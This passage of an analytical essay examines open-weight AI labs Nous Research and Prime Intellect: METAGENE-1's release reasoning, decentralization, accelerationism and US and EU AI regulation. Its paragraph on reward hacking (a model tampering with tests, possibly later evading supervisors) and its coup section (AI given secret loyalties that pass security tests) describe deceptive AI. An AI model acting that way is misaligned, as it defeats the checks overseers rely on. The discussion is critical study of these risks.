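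The founders never answered this directly, partly because Labenz moved straight on to their work in biology. Weisser came closest later, when he advised building in small steps and testing and improving a system before making it accessible to everyone. That would reduce the chance of a bad release, but it does not address a model that passes its tests and improves afterwards.

Weisser also wanted to build a network that even its founders could not stop. He said that Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, could not stop Ethereum even if he wanted to, and that Prime Intellect was setting up its own network along similar lines. He saw this as protection against monopoly, but it would protect a dangerous model running on the network equally well.

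As a compromise, Labenz proposed publishing a model with its knowledge of virology removed. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks but use only a few at a time. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If one expert contained the knowledge of virology, a developer could leave it out. Hagemann said this was possible but doubted that the model would perform as well, because in practice the sub-networks do not divide their work by subject and a developer would have to force them to.

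There is now better evidence for a simpler method, leaving dangerous data out of training. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a later episode of the same podcast, the teams behind two families of biological models, EVO and ESM, excluded data such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans. This greatly reduced the models' performance on dangerous tasks and left the desirable abilities intact. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but EVO and ESM are specialised models, and a general chatbot learns about viruses from many sources. Someone with the weights could also try to put the missing knowledge back, and the smallpox sequence is already online, according to the episode.

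### METAGENE-1

The founders' best example of defensive AI is METAGENE-1, a model of genetic sequences that Prime Intellect built with the University of Southern California and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a group that monitors wastewater for pathogens. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the model, what it can do and why they published it.

The purpose is to detect a new disease early. The think tank IFP explains that a standard PCR test looks for the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance, so it often misses a new one. Metagenomic sequencing breaks up all the DNA and RNA in a sample and reads the fragments. This produces an enormous number of short sequences, nearly all harmless. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm imagines a model that scans billions of these sequences a day from aircraft wastewater and picks out a few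 hundred for closer study.

METAGENE-1 was trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from sewage collected over six months, mostly in cities in California and Missouri. Liu and colleagues estimated that 55% of the fragments came from bacteria, 2% from viruses and 2% from organisms with complex cells, mainly humans. The other 41% matched nothing in the reference database. The model therefore learned the usual genetic contents of sewage, including many sequences that nobody has identified.

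It has 7 billion parameters and works much like Llama, except that it predicts the next few letters of a genetic sequence instead of the next word. Weisser emphasized how little it cost to train. The transcript gives the cost as $2,030,000, but he probably said "twenty, thirty thousand". The usual formula for training compute, 6 × 7 billion parameters × 370 billion tokens, gives about 1.6 × 10²² operations. The team's 32 processors would have needed roughly two weeks for this at the efficiency it reported.

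A model of this kind can detect anomalies by measuring its own surprise. For a sequence of T tokens, the average surprise, or loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing those before it. A familiar sequence has a low loss. The team called anything above 3 an anomaly and tried this on 5,000 sequences of each kind. Sewage had an average loss of 1.24, against 5.22 for human DNA, 5.38 for mouse DNA and 5.83 for random letters. The F1 scores, which combine missed anomalies and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect detector, were between 0.91 and 0.94.

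This was an easy test. The sewage sequences came from the model's own training data, and telling sewage from mouse DNA is much easier than spotting a new virus in sewage. A new coronavirus might resemble familiar ones too closely to cause much surprise. False alarms are also a bigger problem at full scale. A rate of 1% would flag 10 million of every billion sequences, compared with the few hundred that Grimm has in mind. Liu and colleagues call it an early study.

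The result on recognising viruses that infect humans was more convincing. After further training on 1,600 labelled examples, METAGENE-1 averaged 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while the best rival scored 88. The labels came from matches with known viruses, so this result also doesn't show how well the model would recognise a new one. METAGENE-1 looks like a useful research tool that other people could develop into a warning system.

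### Why the team published METAGENE-1

Liu and colleagues considered whether someone might use the model to design dangerous genetic sequences. They decided that it posed "minimal risk" and that its benefits for pandemic monitoring justified open release.

One of their reasons was marginal risk, since similar models of the same size were already public. Another was that METAGENE-1 accepts only genetic sequences, so users can't give it complicated instructions as they could a chatbot. They also pointed out that it was trained on fragments of 100 to 300 base pairs and could handle only 512 tokens at once. In their data a token averages about 4.6 base pairs, so 512 tokens cover about 2,300, while the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000.

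These are good reasons, although Labenz went too far when he called the model "architecturally incapable" of generating new pathogens. Liu and colleagues said only that its design limits such uses. Anyone with the weights and the published training code can try to train the model on longer sequences. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify biological models or build harmful ones. This work required a specialist in early 2025, but that requirement is a weaker protection now. Starting with a model designed to generate sequences would probably still be easier, so the extra risk from METAGENE-1 seems small.

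Liu and colleagues' advice for future models is more demanding. They committed to evaluating safety and misuse thoroughly before releasing more capable models of this type. They said that larger models bring additional risks and called for rigorous assessments of whether developers should release them at all. Prime Intellect repeated the call for evaluations in its own announcement, *METAGENE-1* (2025), and said that safety benchmarks were in development.

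Later developments support that advice. Hassan, Anžel and colleagues report in *A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk* that scientists now have the first viable AI-designed genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. These do not threaten people, but they show that a genomic model can help produce a working virus. Harvard's Belfer Center ranks AI-assisted pathogen design as the most serious long-term threat in this area. It says the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff is still an obstacle, but a weakening one.

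### From one defensive model to a general policy

METAGENE-1 shows that some open models are clearly worth releasing. It can help public health laboratories anywhere, and it is hard to think of much harm a criminal could do with it. Weisser cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, as another model with large benefits and little risk. He is probably right that there are many more such models to build and that they are cheap compared with what they could achieve.

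The case for publishing METAGENE-1 rested on what the model could not do, so it does not justify publishing every model. A general language model takes instructions, writes code and discusses almost any subject, so the reassurance about short sequences does not apply to it. Labenz said he was not sure a general-purpose AI scientist would share METAGENE-1's safe design. Weisser answered by describing a planned model of the cell and a simple autonomous scientist, with guardrails and people overseeing it. Those might be good safeguards on Prime Intellect's own servers, but someone who downloaded the scientist could remove them.

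METAGENE-1 also counts against the claim that defenders need the same systems as attackers. Someone designing a virus would want a model that generates long sequences and perhaps a chatbot that explains laboratory methods, while people monitoring sewage need a model that recognises what is unusual. Prime Intellect could build the monitoring model without publishing the tools an attacker would want, so the example supports investing in defence more than it supports openness in general.

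Detection is also only the first part of a defence. Weisser said that another pandemic would not be a problem once society had early detection, vaccines and other protections in place. But people still have to collect samples, make vaccines and persuade others to take them, and giving laboratories downloadable models doesn't make any of this much faster. Early warning might save a few valuable weeks, but an attacker with better tools might also need less time than before.

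The strongest lesson from METAGENE-1 may be the procedure its team followed. The team asked what the model could do, who might abuse it and what was already available before deciding to publish. It also accepted that the answer might be different next time. Hagemann, a founder of Prime Intellect, co-wrote the paper, so he has endorsed this approach for at least one kind of model. It is less clear how much credit the company as a whole deserves, since Weisser said that the partners had done the research while Prime Intellect helped with computing power and training.

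### Later releases and statements

Prime Intellect has aimed to build open superintelligence since before the interview. The November 2024 announcement of INTELLECT-1, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *INTELLECT-1 Release*, gave the eventual aim as "open source AGI" (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). One reader replied "This seems bad, if true" and asked if anyone had thought of contacting the company. In *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (February 2025), the company said it wanted to enable "anyone to build frontier AI".

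In May 2025, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues reported in *INTELLECT-2* that they had used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers belonging to contributors who did not need permission to join. This was a step towards the network Weisser had described. The abstract presents the work as an engineering achievement.

The INTELLECT-3 announcement that November is more revealing because the model was much larger, with 106 billion parameters. The announcement reported scores for mathematics, coding, science and reasoning, but no test of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and it did not mention misuse, alignment or extinction. Yet Weisser had told Labenz that it was reasonable for the big labs to have people try to misuse their models before release.

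In the company's defence, INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air, which was already public, and was probably not capable enough to add much danger. But it is also an example of what Labenz was worried about. Further training made a published model more capable after any pre-release testing had been done, and anyone can now use the same methods to improve it again. The announcement says that the scores were still rising.

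Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is the closest the company has come to alignment research. Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. The researchers argued that bad score design, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for reward hacking, and that developers also need to understand when and why hacks emerge during training. Reward hacking bears on loss of control, because a capable system that learned to cheat its scorer might later evade its supervisors. However, the researchers introduced it as an obstacle to scaling up reinforcement learning, which is a commercial problem as well as a safety one.

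In a July 2026 announcement, Prime Intellect described itself as "racing the most well-funded closed labs in the world" towards open superintelligence. It planned to automate AI research and build models that keep learning while customers use them. Both plans make testing harder, because automated research could produce new models faster than people can examine them, and a model that keeps learning may behave differently after it passes a test. The announcement discussed neither problem. Weisser's public themes have also shifted away from catastrophic risk. AI Engineer's 2026 profile lists training environments, customer feedback and the cost of specialised models among his main ideas, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

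The founders may still be thinking about the subject. Labenz asked them about it for much of an hour in 2025, and there is no known comparable interview from 2026.

### When Prime Intellect would withhold weights

Prime Intellect has no known policy on when it would refuse to publish a model. None of the posts listed on its blog from April 2024 to June 2026 has a title that refers to a safety framework or release policy. A policy could exist elsewhere or inside the company, but outsiders could not hold the company to an unpublished one.

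The commitment in the METAGENE-1 paper is the nearest substitute. It covers pathogen-detection models, but it doesn't specify which results would stop a release or who would judge them. No post title on that list refers to the safety benchmarks that the company said it was developing.

A useful policy for INTELLECT models could be short. It would list the abilities that rule out publication, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and commit the company to testing for them after removing safeguards and training the model further, since users can do both. It would also have to specify what happens if a model fails these tests. Prime Intellect could keep the weights on its own servers, but then it would be one more company with exclusive control of a powerful model, the outcome its founders most want to avoid.

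## Decentralization as protection against concentrated power, and its overlap with accelerationism

Nous Research and Prime Intellect imagine different futures, but both conclude that advanced AI is safest when many people hold it. Their reasoning resembles the old argument for dividing a government's powers among several branches. It also overlaps with accelerationism, a family of views in favor of faster technological progress, though a person can accept either one without the other.

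### The balance-of-power argument

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive economic, political or military power to whoever controls it.
2. Anyone who controls it alone may abuse that power, or lose it to somebody who will.
3. If many people and institutions hold comparable systems, they can check one another, so none can dominate the rest.
4. Domination by a sole holder could be permanent, while society can probably recover from the harms that wide distribution brings.
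5. Wide distribution therefore lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe.

People who make this argument often leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it. If giving everybody a powerful system could itself end civilisation, preventing a dictatorship would not justify doing so.

The best support for the first two premises comes from Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, rather than from either company. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) starts from the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Emperors could not watch everybody, and they relied on local officials who diluted their orders. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, and Buterin thinks AI could remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that a political elite of 500 could control a whole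 country with similar tools. Robot armies would remove another check, the people in the chain of command, whom he credits with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open.

None of this requires the AI to malfunction. A dictator would be secure precisely because the machines obeyed.

Buterin also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The proposed monopolists included companies, governments and an international body. Most respondents preferred the delay in all nine polls, and in seven they did so by at least two to one. His followers are not a random sample, but the result is awkward for both sides. It suggests that people distrust every candidate for sole control, as the labs would expect, but also that many would accept a third option the labs seldom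 consider, in which nobody builds the system for a while.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among pseudonymous Twitter users. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as Beff Jezos. In a March 2023 discussion, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the group bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

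Beff set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from a hypothesis in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up. Life does this, and intelligence helps life do it better. He regards capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources towards whatever proves useful. The aim of e/acc is to speed up the whole process.

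Beff's case against regulation borrows Fisher's theorem from population genetics, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. He infers that a society adapts best when it permits many experiments. Central planners, in his view, suppress variety and have models of society too simple for them to steer it well. He adds that a hierarchy copes badly when somebody corrupts its leaders. Nous raises a similar concern when it asks whether Trump or Harris should license machine intelligence.

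The appeal to Fisher doesn't cover catastrophic risk, because selection requires survivors. A city can end up with better restaurants after a thousand bad ones fail, but an experiment that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it. Beff also moves too quickly from what physics favours to what people should want. One reader of his notes objected with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because her death would return her nutrients to the universe.

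Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he expects intelligence to move to other materials. Someone who accepts this has much less reason to mind if AI replaces people. The labs talk differently. Nous's slogan is "Artificial intelligence made human", and Weisser hopes people will stay in charge of their AI workforce.

The two positions also differ on monopoly. Beff values competition because it produces variety, but he wants governments to leave markets alone. If a free market produced one dominant AI company, he would have reason to regret it but few remedies consistent with his views.

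### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described it as denouncing efforts to regulate technology. Fortune (2023) quoted his belief in a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that spirals upward forever, an idea close to the "technocapital singularity" in Beff's notes. In a passage that appears in *Marc Andreessen*, a post on the Scanalyst forum, he treated "existential risk", "sustainability" and "social responsibility" as names for a long campaign against technology.

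His main argument about AI is that slowing it down kills people. 404 Media quoted him as writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that such preventable deaths are a form of murder. Nous makes the point more mildly, warning that fear-based rules could prevent a cure for cancer.

Delaying advanced AI does cause harm, but rushing it might too. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation (1% of roughly 8 billion people), without counting future generations. Andreessen could reply that a year's delay would reduce the risk by far less than that, or not at all. He might be right, but he would then have to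 argue about the size of the risk instead of calling it a slogan.

### d/acc

Buterin wrote his 2023 essay partly in response to the manifesto. He agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, and says he is sympathetic to e/acc in many contexts. But he regards AI as a new type of mind that may surpass ours, and he takes the risk of human extinction seriously. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10%.

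His answer is to be selective about what to accelerate. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance before others. He wants faster progress on technologies such as air filtering, vaccines, secure computers and tools for spotting misinformation. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with little central power survive among stronger neighbours. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, presented d/acc as an alternative both to mindless acceleration and to a pause enforced by a world government.

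It is less clear who would pay for all this. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, liked the essay but observed that Buterin says profit will not steer technology in the right direction and does not specify how to change markets so that it would. Companies tend to supply too little safety because it benefits people who haven't paid for it.

AI safety researchers raised a different objection, that defences take decades to build while superintelligence might be only a few years away. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling criticism he had received and proposed two responses. He would begin with legal liability, mainly for users but also for those who develop and deploy AI, and possibly for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for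 one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. Because one set of signatures would cover every chip, no government could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin admits that both measures are temporary, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with Weisser's plan for a network that, like Ethereum, nobody could stop, because Buterin wants a way to stop the industrial hardware that a powerful AI network would probably need.

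Buterin also criticised people who are enthusiastic about "decentralized AI" but pay too little attention to defence. He wrote that they might prevent the particular dictatorship they fear, but that where attack is easier than defence, the world would still face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. He did not name any company.

### Where the labs agree with each doctrine

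| | Speed | Regulation | Extinction risk | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | As fast as possible | Leave it to markets | Rejects "alarmism" | No special role |
| Techno-Optimist Manifesto | Any slowing of AI costs lives | Opposes it | A slogan of technology's enemies | Expects AI to prevent deaths, including from pandemics |
| d/acc | Defensive technology first | Liability, then a pause in computing if needed | Serious | Central |
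| Nous Research | Against rules that hold back open AI | Against licences, though Quesnelle accepts owners' liability | "Hypothetical"; Quesnelle is undecided about superintelligence | Open inspection and cryptography |
| Prime Intellect | Racing to build open superintelligence | Weisser would regulate closed models more than open ones | Weisser fears central control more | Equal access for defenders, and METAGENE-1 |

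Nous Research is closest to Andreessen on speed and regulation. It writes in its ethics essay that no entity should be able to "hijack or veto technological progress", and it accuses parts of the industry of deliberately confusing catastrophic risk with chatbots saying controversial things. That complaint is fair about some refusals, but it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Nous is closer to d/acc when it complains that alignment researchers neglect cryptographic security and promote regulation instead.

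The essay's web page also includes the phrase "The AI accelerator company". This could refer to e/acc or be a pun on the chips that engineers call AI accelerators, so it is not enough to establish support for e/acc.

Prime Intellect has a clearer link to d/acc. Buterin thanked Weisser for feedback on the 2023 essay, but that doesn't show Weisser agreed with it, since Buterin also thanked Nate Soares, who is among the people most worried about extinction. METAGENE-1 is a stronger connection because it favours defenders. The INTELLECT models are harder to fit into d/acc because they are general-purpose, and Prime Intellect has not explained why publishing them would help defence more than attack.

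### The same fear among people who want more caution

Some of the most detailed work on concentrated power comes from researchers who also worry about losing control of AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. Their starting point is that anyone who seizes a country has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and civil servants, and that AI could replace those people. They describe three ways this might happen:

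- A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him.
- The leader of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few insiders could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves until they were strong enough to take over.

This supports the first two premises of the balance-of-power argument, and the researchers want more than one institution to have access to advanced systems. But they recommend sharing access with several accountable parties, auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from independent suppliers. A country could do all of that without letting everyone download the weights.

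Their analysis also creates a problem for user-controlled alignment. If human soldiers have protected democracy by refusing unlawful orders, AI soldiers should be able to refuse them too. Nous trains its models to follow whoever writes the system prompt, and a coup leader could write one. Nous could answer that the resistance would have equally obedient machines, but that would help only if the resistance also had enough computers to run them.

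In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that centralising access can seem a reasonable response. But he objects that a handful of companies would then decide who may work on the most advanced systems and which research they may do. Anthropic, for instance, had adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thought the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make.

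He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to the best models. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Aviation illustrates error correction well, but it is a poor argument for minimal regulation because aircraft need official approval before they can carry passengers.

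Konwinski's plan resembles letting universities hold the weights under conditions, and Nous would probably object to the gatekeepers in both. He does not explain who would govern the commons or which of its models it would publish.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

Mutual checks work best when each party can see what the others are doing and retaliate. Nick Bostrom described what happens when they can't in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Somebody would eventually use one, and other people's bombs would not protect the victims.

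A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that N people hold a dangerous system and each has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
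| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The value of p is invented, and the real value is probably far smaller, or zero, for most models. The calculation also treats everyone alike, but a president or chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be much more likely than a random person to misuse it, and could do more lasting damage. The table leaves out this danger, which is the one that worries the labs most.

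The example also leaves out defence. With 10 million holders, it implies ten catastrophic attempts a year, and defenders would have to stop 99.9% of them to bring the annual risk down to about 1%. Stopping that many is more plausible for software attacks than for disease, and evidence is needed to settle whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Retaliation would not make up for weaker defences in biology because, as Buterin points out, someone can release an engineered virus without anyone learning who made it.

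Bostrom thought that a world with "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, might need far more surveillance and global government. His extreme example was a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would upload video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin quotes the idea as an example of what he wants to avoid, and Weisser fears world government too, both with good reason. But if a dangerous technology spreads before the defences exist, frightened voters may well demand that kind of surveillance. People who want to avoid it should therefore care a great deal that the vaccine factories and software repairs come before the release.

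### More competitors in the race

Spreading the ability to build advanced AI also adds competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can move faster by skimping on safety, and the first to succeed wins. In this model, extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

The labs could reasonably reply that teams cut corners because they expect the winner to take everything. If everyone will have the technology shortly afterwards, coming first is worth less, and a team loses less by spending another six months on testing. Leading companies were also competing long before Prime Intellect existed, so a small lab that trails them may add little pressure.

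However, open publication also shortens the leader's advantage. A company two years ahead can stop to investigate a worrying result without losing its place, but not if its rivals can download a nearly equal model next month. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the open models are to the leading ones. A lab that stays far behind does little to speed up the race, but it also does little to check the leaders' power. Both effects grow stronger as a lab catches up, which Prime Intellect wants to do.

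Plans to centralize control of AI can also involve a race. Buterin discusses a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. He thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather limit everybody equally.

### If none of the systems is under control

People who favor having many competing AIs sometimes call this "polytheistic AI". They argue that no single system will grow much stronger than the rest, so a balance of power will survive even when all of them are smarter than people.

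Buterin, who has seen a similar problem with Ethereum, doubts that the balance would last. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. With superintelligent AI, the strongest system might improve itself and pull ahead before anybody could respond. Labenz also told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that he was not sure a stable balance was realistic, although he had not heard a credible plan from anyone else.

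Even if the balance lasts, it would be a balance among AIs. Many systems, each with a different wrong goal, might restrain one another and still leave humanity with no say. Buterin thinks people would end up as pets. Nielsen found this plausible but too broad, pointing out that computers play chess far better than people but have not taken over the world championship. However, chess programs don't try to acquire anything outside the game, so they are weak evidence about systems that run companies.

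A better reply for the labs is that different systems may fail in different ways. If one AI tries to deceive its owner, another that was trained differently might expose it. That would be an advantage, but publishing weights does not guarantee this kind of diversity. Hermes 4 405B and INTELLECT-3 were both built from other companies' models. If thousands of developers start from the same few published models, their systems may all have the same hidden flaw. The diversity argument therefore supports training new models independently more than it supports modifying existing ones.

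### Weights without computers

Open weights distribute the model but not the machines that run it, and an advanced AI system's power would depend partly on how many copies could work at once. If a company has a million processors and a university has a thousand, the company can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model, so sharing the weights doesn't make the two equals.

Konwinski says that the full cost of a new frontier model now reaches billions of dollars and that computing power on this scale is increasingly scarce. Weisser similarly told Labenz that when Nvidia's H100 processors were in short supply, the biggest buyers paid extra and got theirs first. But by early 2025 the shortage had eased, and Prime Intellect's customers could rent a thousand H100s on demand, which Weisser said had been impossible three to six months before.

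That is useful to a university or a small company, but the largest companies operate on a far greater scale. At the $1.49 an hour that Labenz quoted for a newer H200 processor, a thousand would cost about $36,000 a day, and $1 billion would keep them running for roughly 77 years. A rental market also tends to favour the highest bidder, so it may fail the public in an emergency, when governments and large companies would bid most.

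The labs propose combining many small contributions of hardware through decentralized training. This addresses the right problem, because an independent group that could assemble enough hardware would depend less on what larger companies chose to publish. But unless the pooled network is big enough to rival the leading companies and its contributors have a real say in how it is used, the balance-of-power argument supports Konwinski's shared public computing at least as well as it supports publishing weights. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded computing commons would not match the budgets of the largest private labs.

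## What the labs have said and signed on regulation

Nous Research and Prime Intellect have mostly criticised regulation in general terms. Nous's 2024 essay attacks licensing without naming a law. Weisser spent only a few minutes of his early 2025 interview criticising the EU's AI Act and a California bill. In July 2026 both companies signed an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open weights. None of these statements goes through a law clause by clause, and the laws are milder than their critics suggest.

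| Measure | Main demands on AI developers | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | Tell the government about large training runs, safety tests and protection of weights | Companies training very large models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, outside audits, a way to shut the model down, reasonable care against mass harm | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
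| EU AI Act (2024) | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, plus risk testing for the most capable models | Providers of general-purpose models of any size, with some exemptions for open ones | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
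| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Large developers of such models | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Published risk plans, incident reports, independent audits | Developers of the largest models, in tiers | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Ability to slow or stop a model, and obedience to emergency orders | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a hosted model | In a House committee |

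### The 2023 order and "licenses to do math"

President Biden's order required companies that trained very large models to submit reports, but it did not require them to get permission to train or release anything. It also called for a study of open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department agency that did the study advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

Neither lab has a clear position on the order. Weisser came closest to stating one when he said that under the previous administration America had been "on track to repeat" Europe's mistake, but he did not name the order, which Trump had already revoked.

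In its essay, Nous Research claims that regulators "are beginning to mandate licenses to build AI technologies" and asks what will happen if people need licences "to do math". This was a poor description of the law in late 2024. The American order called for reports, and SB 1047 called for a safety plan. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission, but they can release the models without waiting for its approval.

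Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did recommend licensing to the Senate in May 2023, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in a legislative plan that September. Nous was right to take the idea seriously, but it described the proposal as if it were becoming the rule.

The phrase about mathematics is also inaccurate. A compute threshold applies only to calculations that use an enormous number of operations, whatever their purpose, so it doesn't require a licence for mathematics in general.

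A better argument for Nous would be that officials who collect reports on very large models may later lower the threshold, or require developers to get permission instead of filing reports. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by keeping the minimum training cost of $100 million in the statute, though a state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027.

### SB 1047 and the labs' dependence on Meta

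That minimum was more than either lab had announced in funding when Weisser gave his interview, so SB 1047 would not have applied to their own models. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million further training someone else's covered model, far more than a small start-up would normally spend.

SB 1047 could still have hurt small open-model labs indirectly. A model's original developer would have had to take reasonable care over versions that other people made cheaply. If Meta's later Llama models had crossed the threshold, Meta might have decided that publishing the weights was too risky, and Nous built its largest Hermes models from Llama. This is the strongest argument that the bill threatened small labs, but Weisser didn't make it.

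According to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he mainly said that people who had argued for the California bill now thought it should have been a national law. This is an objection to who passes the law, not its contents. He added that some of the biggest funders of AI policy work regretted their donations and would say so publicly, but he named nobody, so this is weak evidence.

Nathan Labenz, the host, had changed his mind about the bill more than once. He opposed a draft that seemed to give too much power to a small appointed panel, but thought the final version was reasonable. He summarised it as requiring frontier developers to have a safety plan, publish it and accept some scrutiny. This slightly understates the bill, which also required a means of shutting models down. Legislators had dropped a proposed new agency, but they kept a nine-member panel as a board within an existing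 agency.

Weisser did not dispute the summary. He called the large labs' existing precautions "very reasonable", so he seems to object mainly to making them compulsory. But voluntary precautions are least reliable when a company is behind its competitors and short of money, which is also when the public most needs them.

### Weisser on the EU AI Act

Weisser was harsher about Europe, which he and Hagemann had both left, partly because of its regulation. He predicted the AI Act would be remembered as one of the worst ideas for the continent. He said it had improved nothing for anyone and had made things harder for small AI companies. He knew some of the people responsible, though, and thought they had meant well.

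He has a point about small companies, because the Act, unlike the American measures, applies to providers of general-purpose models of any size. Even a developer that publishes its model openly needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These requirements are a modest burden for a lab that already publishes its datasets, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3, though the lab may still have to pay a lawyer.

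But Weisser was judging the Act before most of it applied. The duties for general-purpose models began about half a year after the interview, so nobody could yet know whether they would do any good. The prospect of regulation can discourage investors, but Weisser also said that Europe had barely had an AI industry to begin with. If so, the Act can't be the main reason Europe lacks one.

He overlooked that the EU had already adopted a limited version of his proposal for stricter rules on closed models. Under the Act, open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they are capable enough to pose "systemic risk."

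Weisser also complained more generally that regulation moves computing elsewhere. After China banned Bitcoin mining, much of it went to the United States, and he said that data centres were now growing in places with lighter rules, such as Malaysia and Singapore. He took this as a reason not to regulate computing at all, though it is a good argument for international agreement.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

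Nous's essay and Weisser's interview both came before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, so they can't show what either lab thinks of these laws. It is unclear whether either lab has commented on the laws elsewhere.

The labs' earlier objections would be harder to apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law requires a licence, and most of the duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have stopped an open release, but Governor Hochul had the bill rewritten along the lines of SB 53.

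SB 53 even includes something the labs want. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most forceful American intervention relied on export controls, a power that neither lab had discussed. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*).

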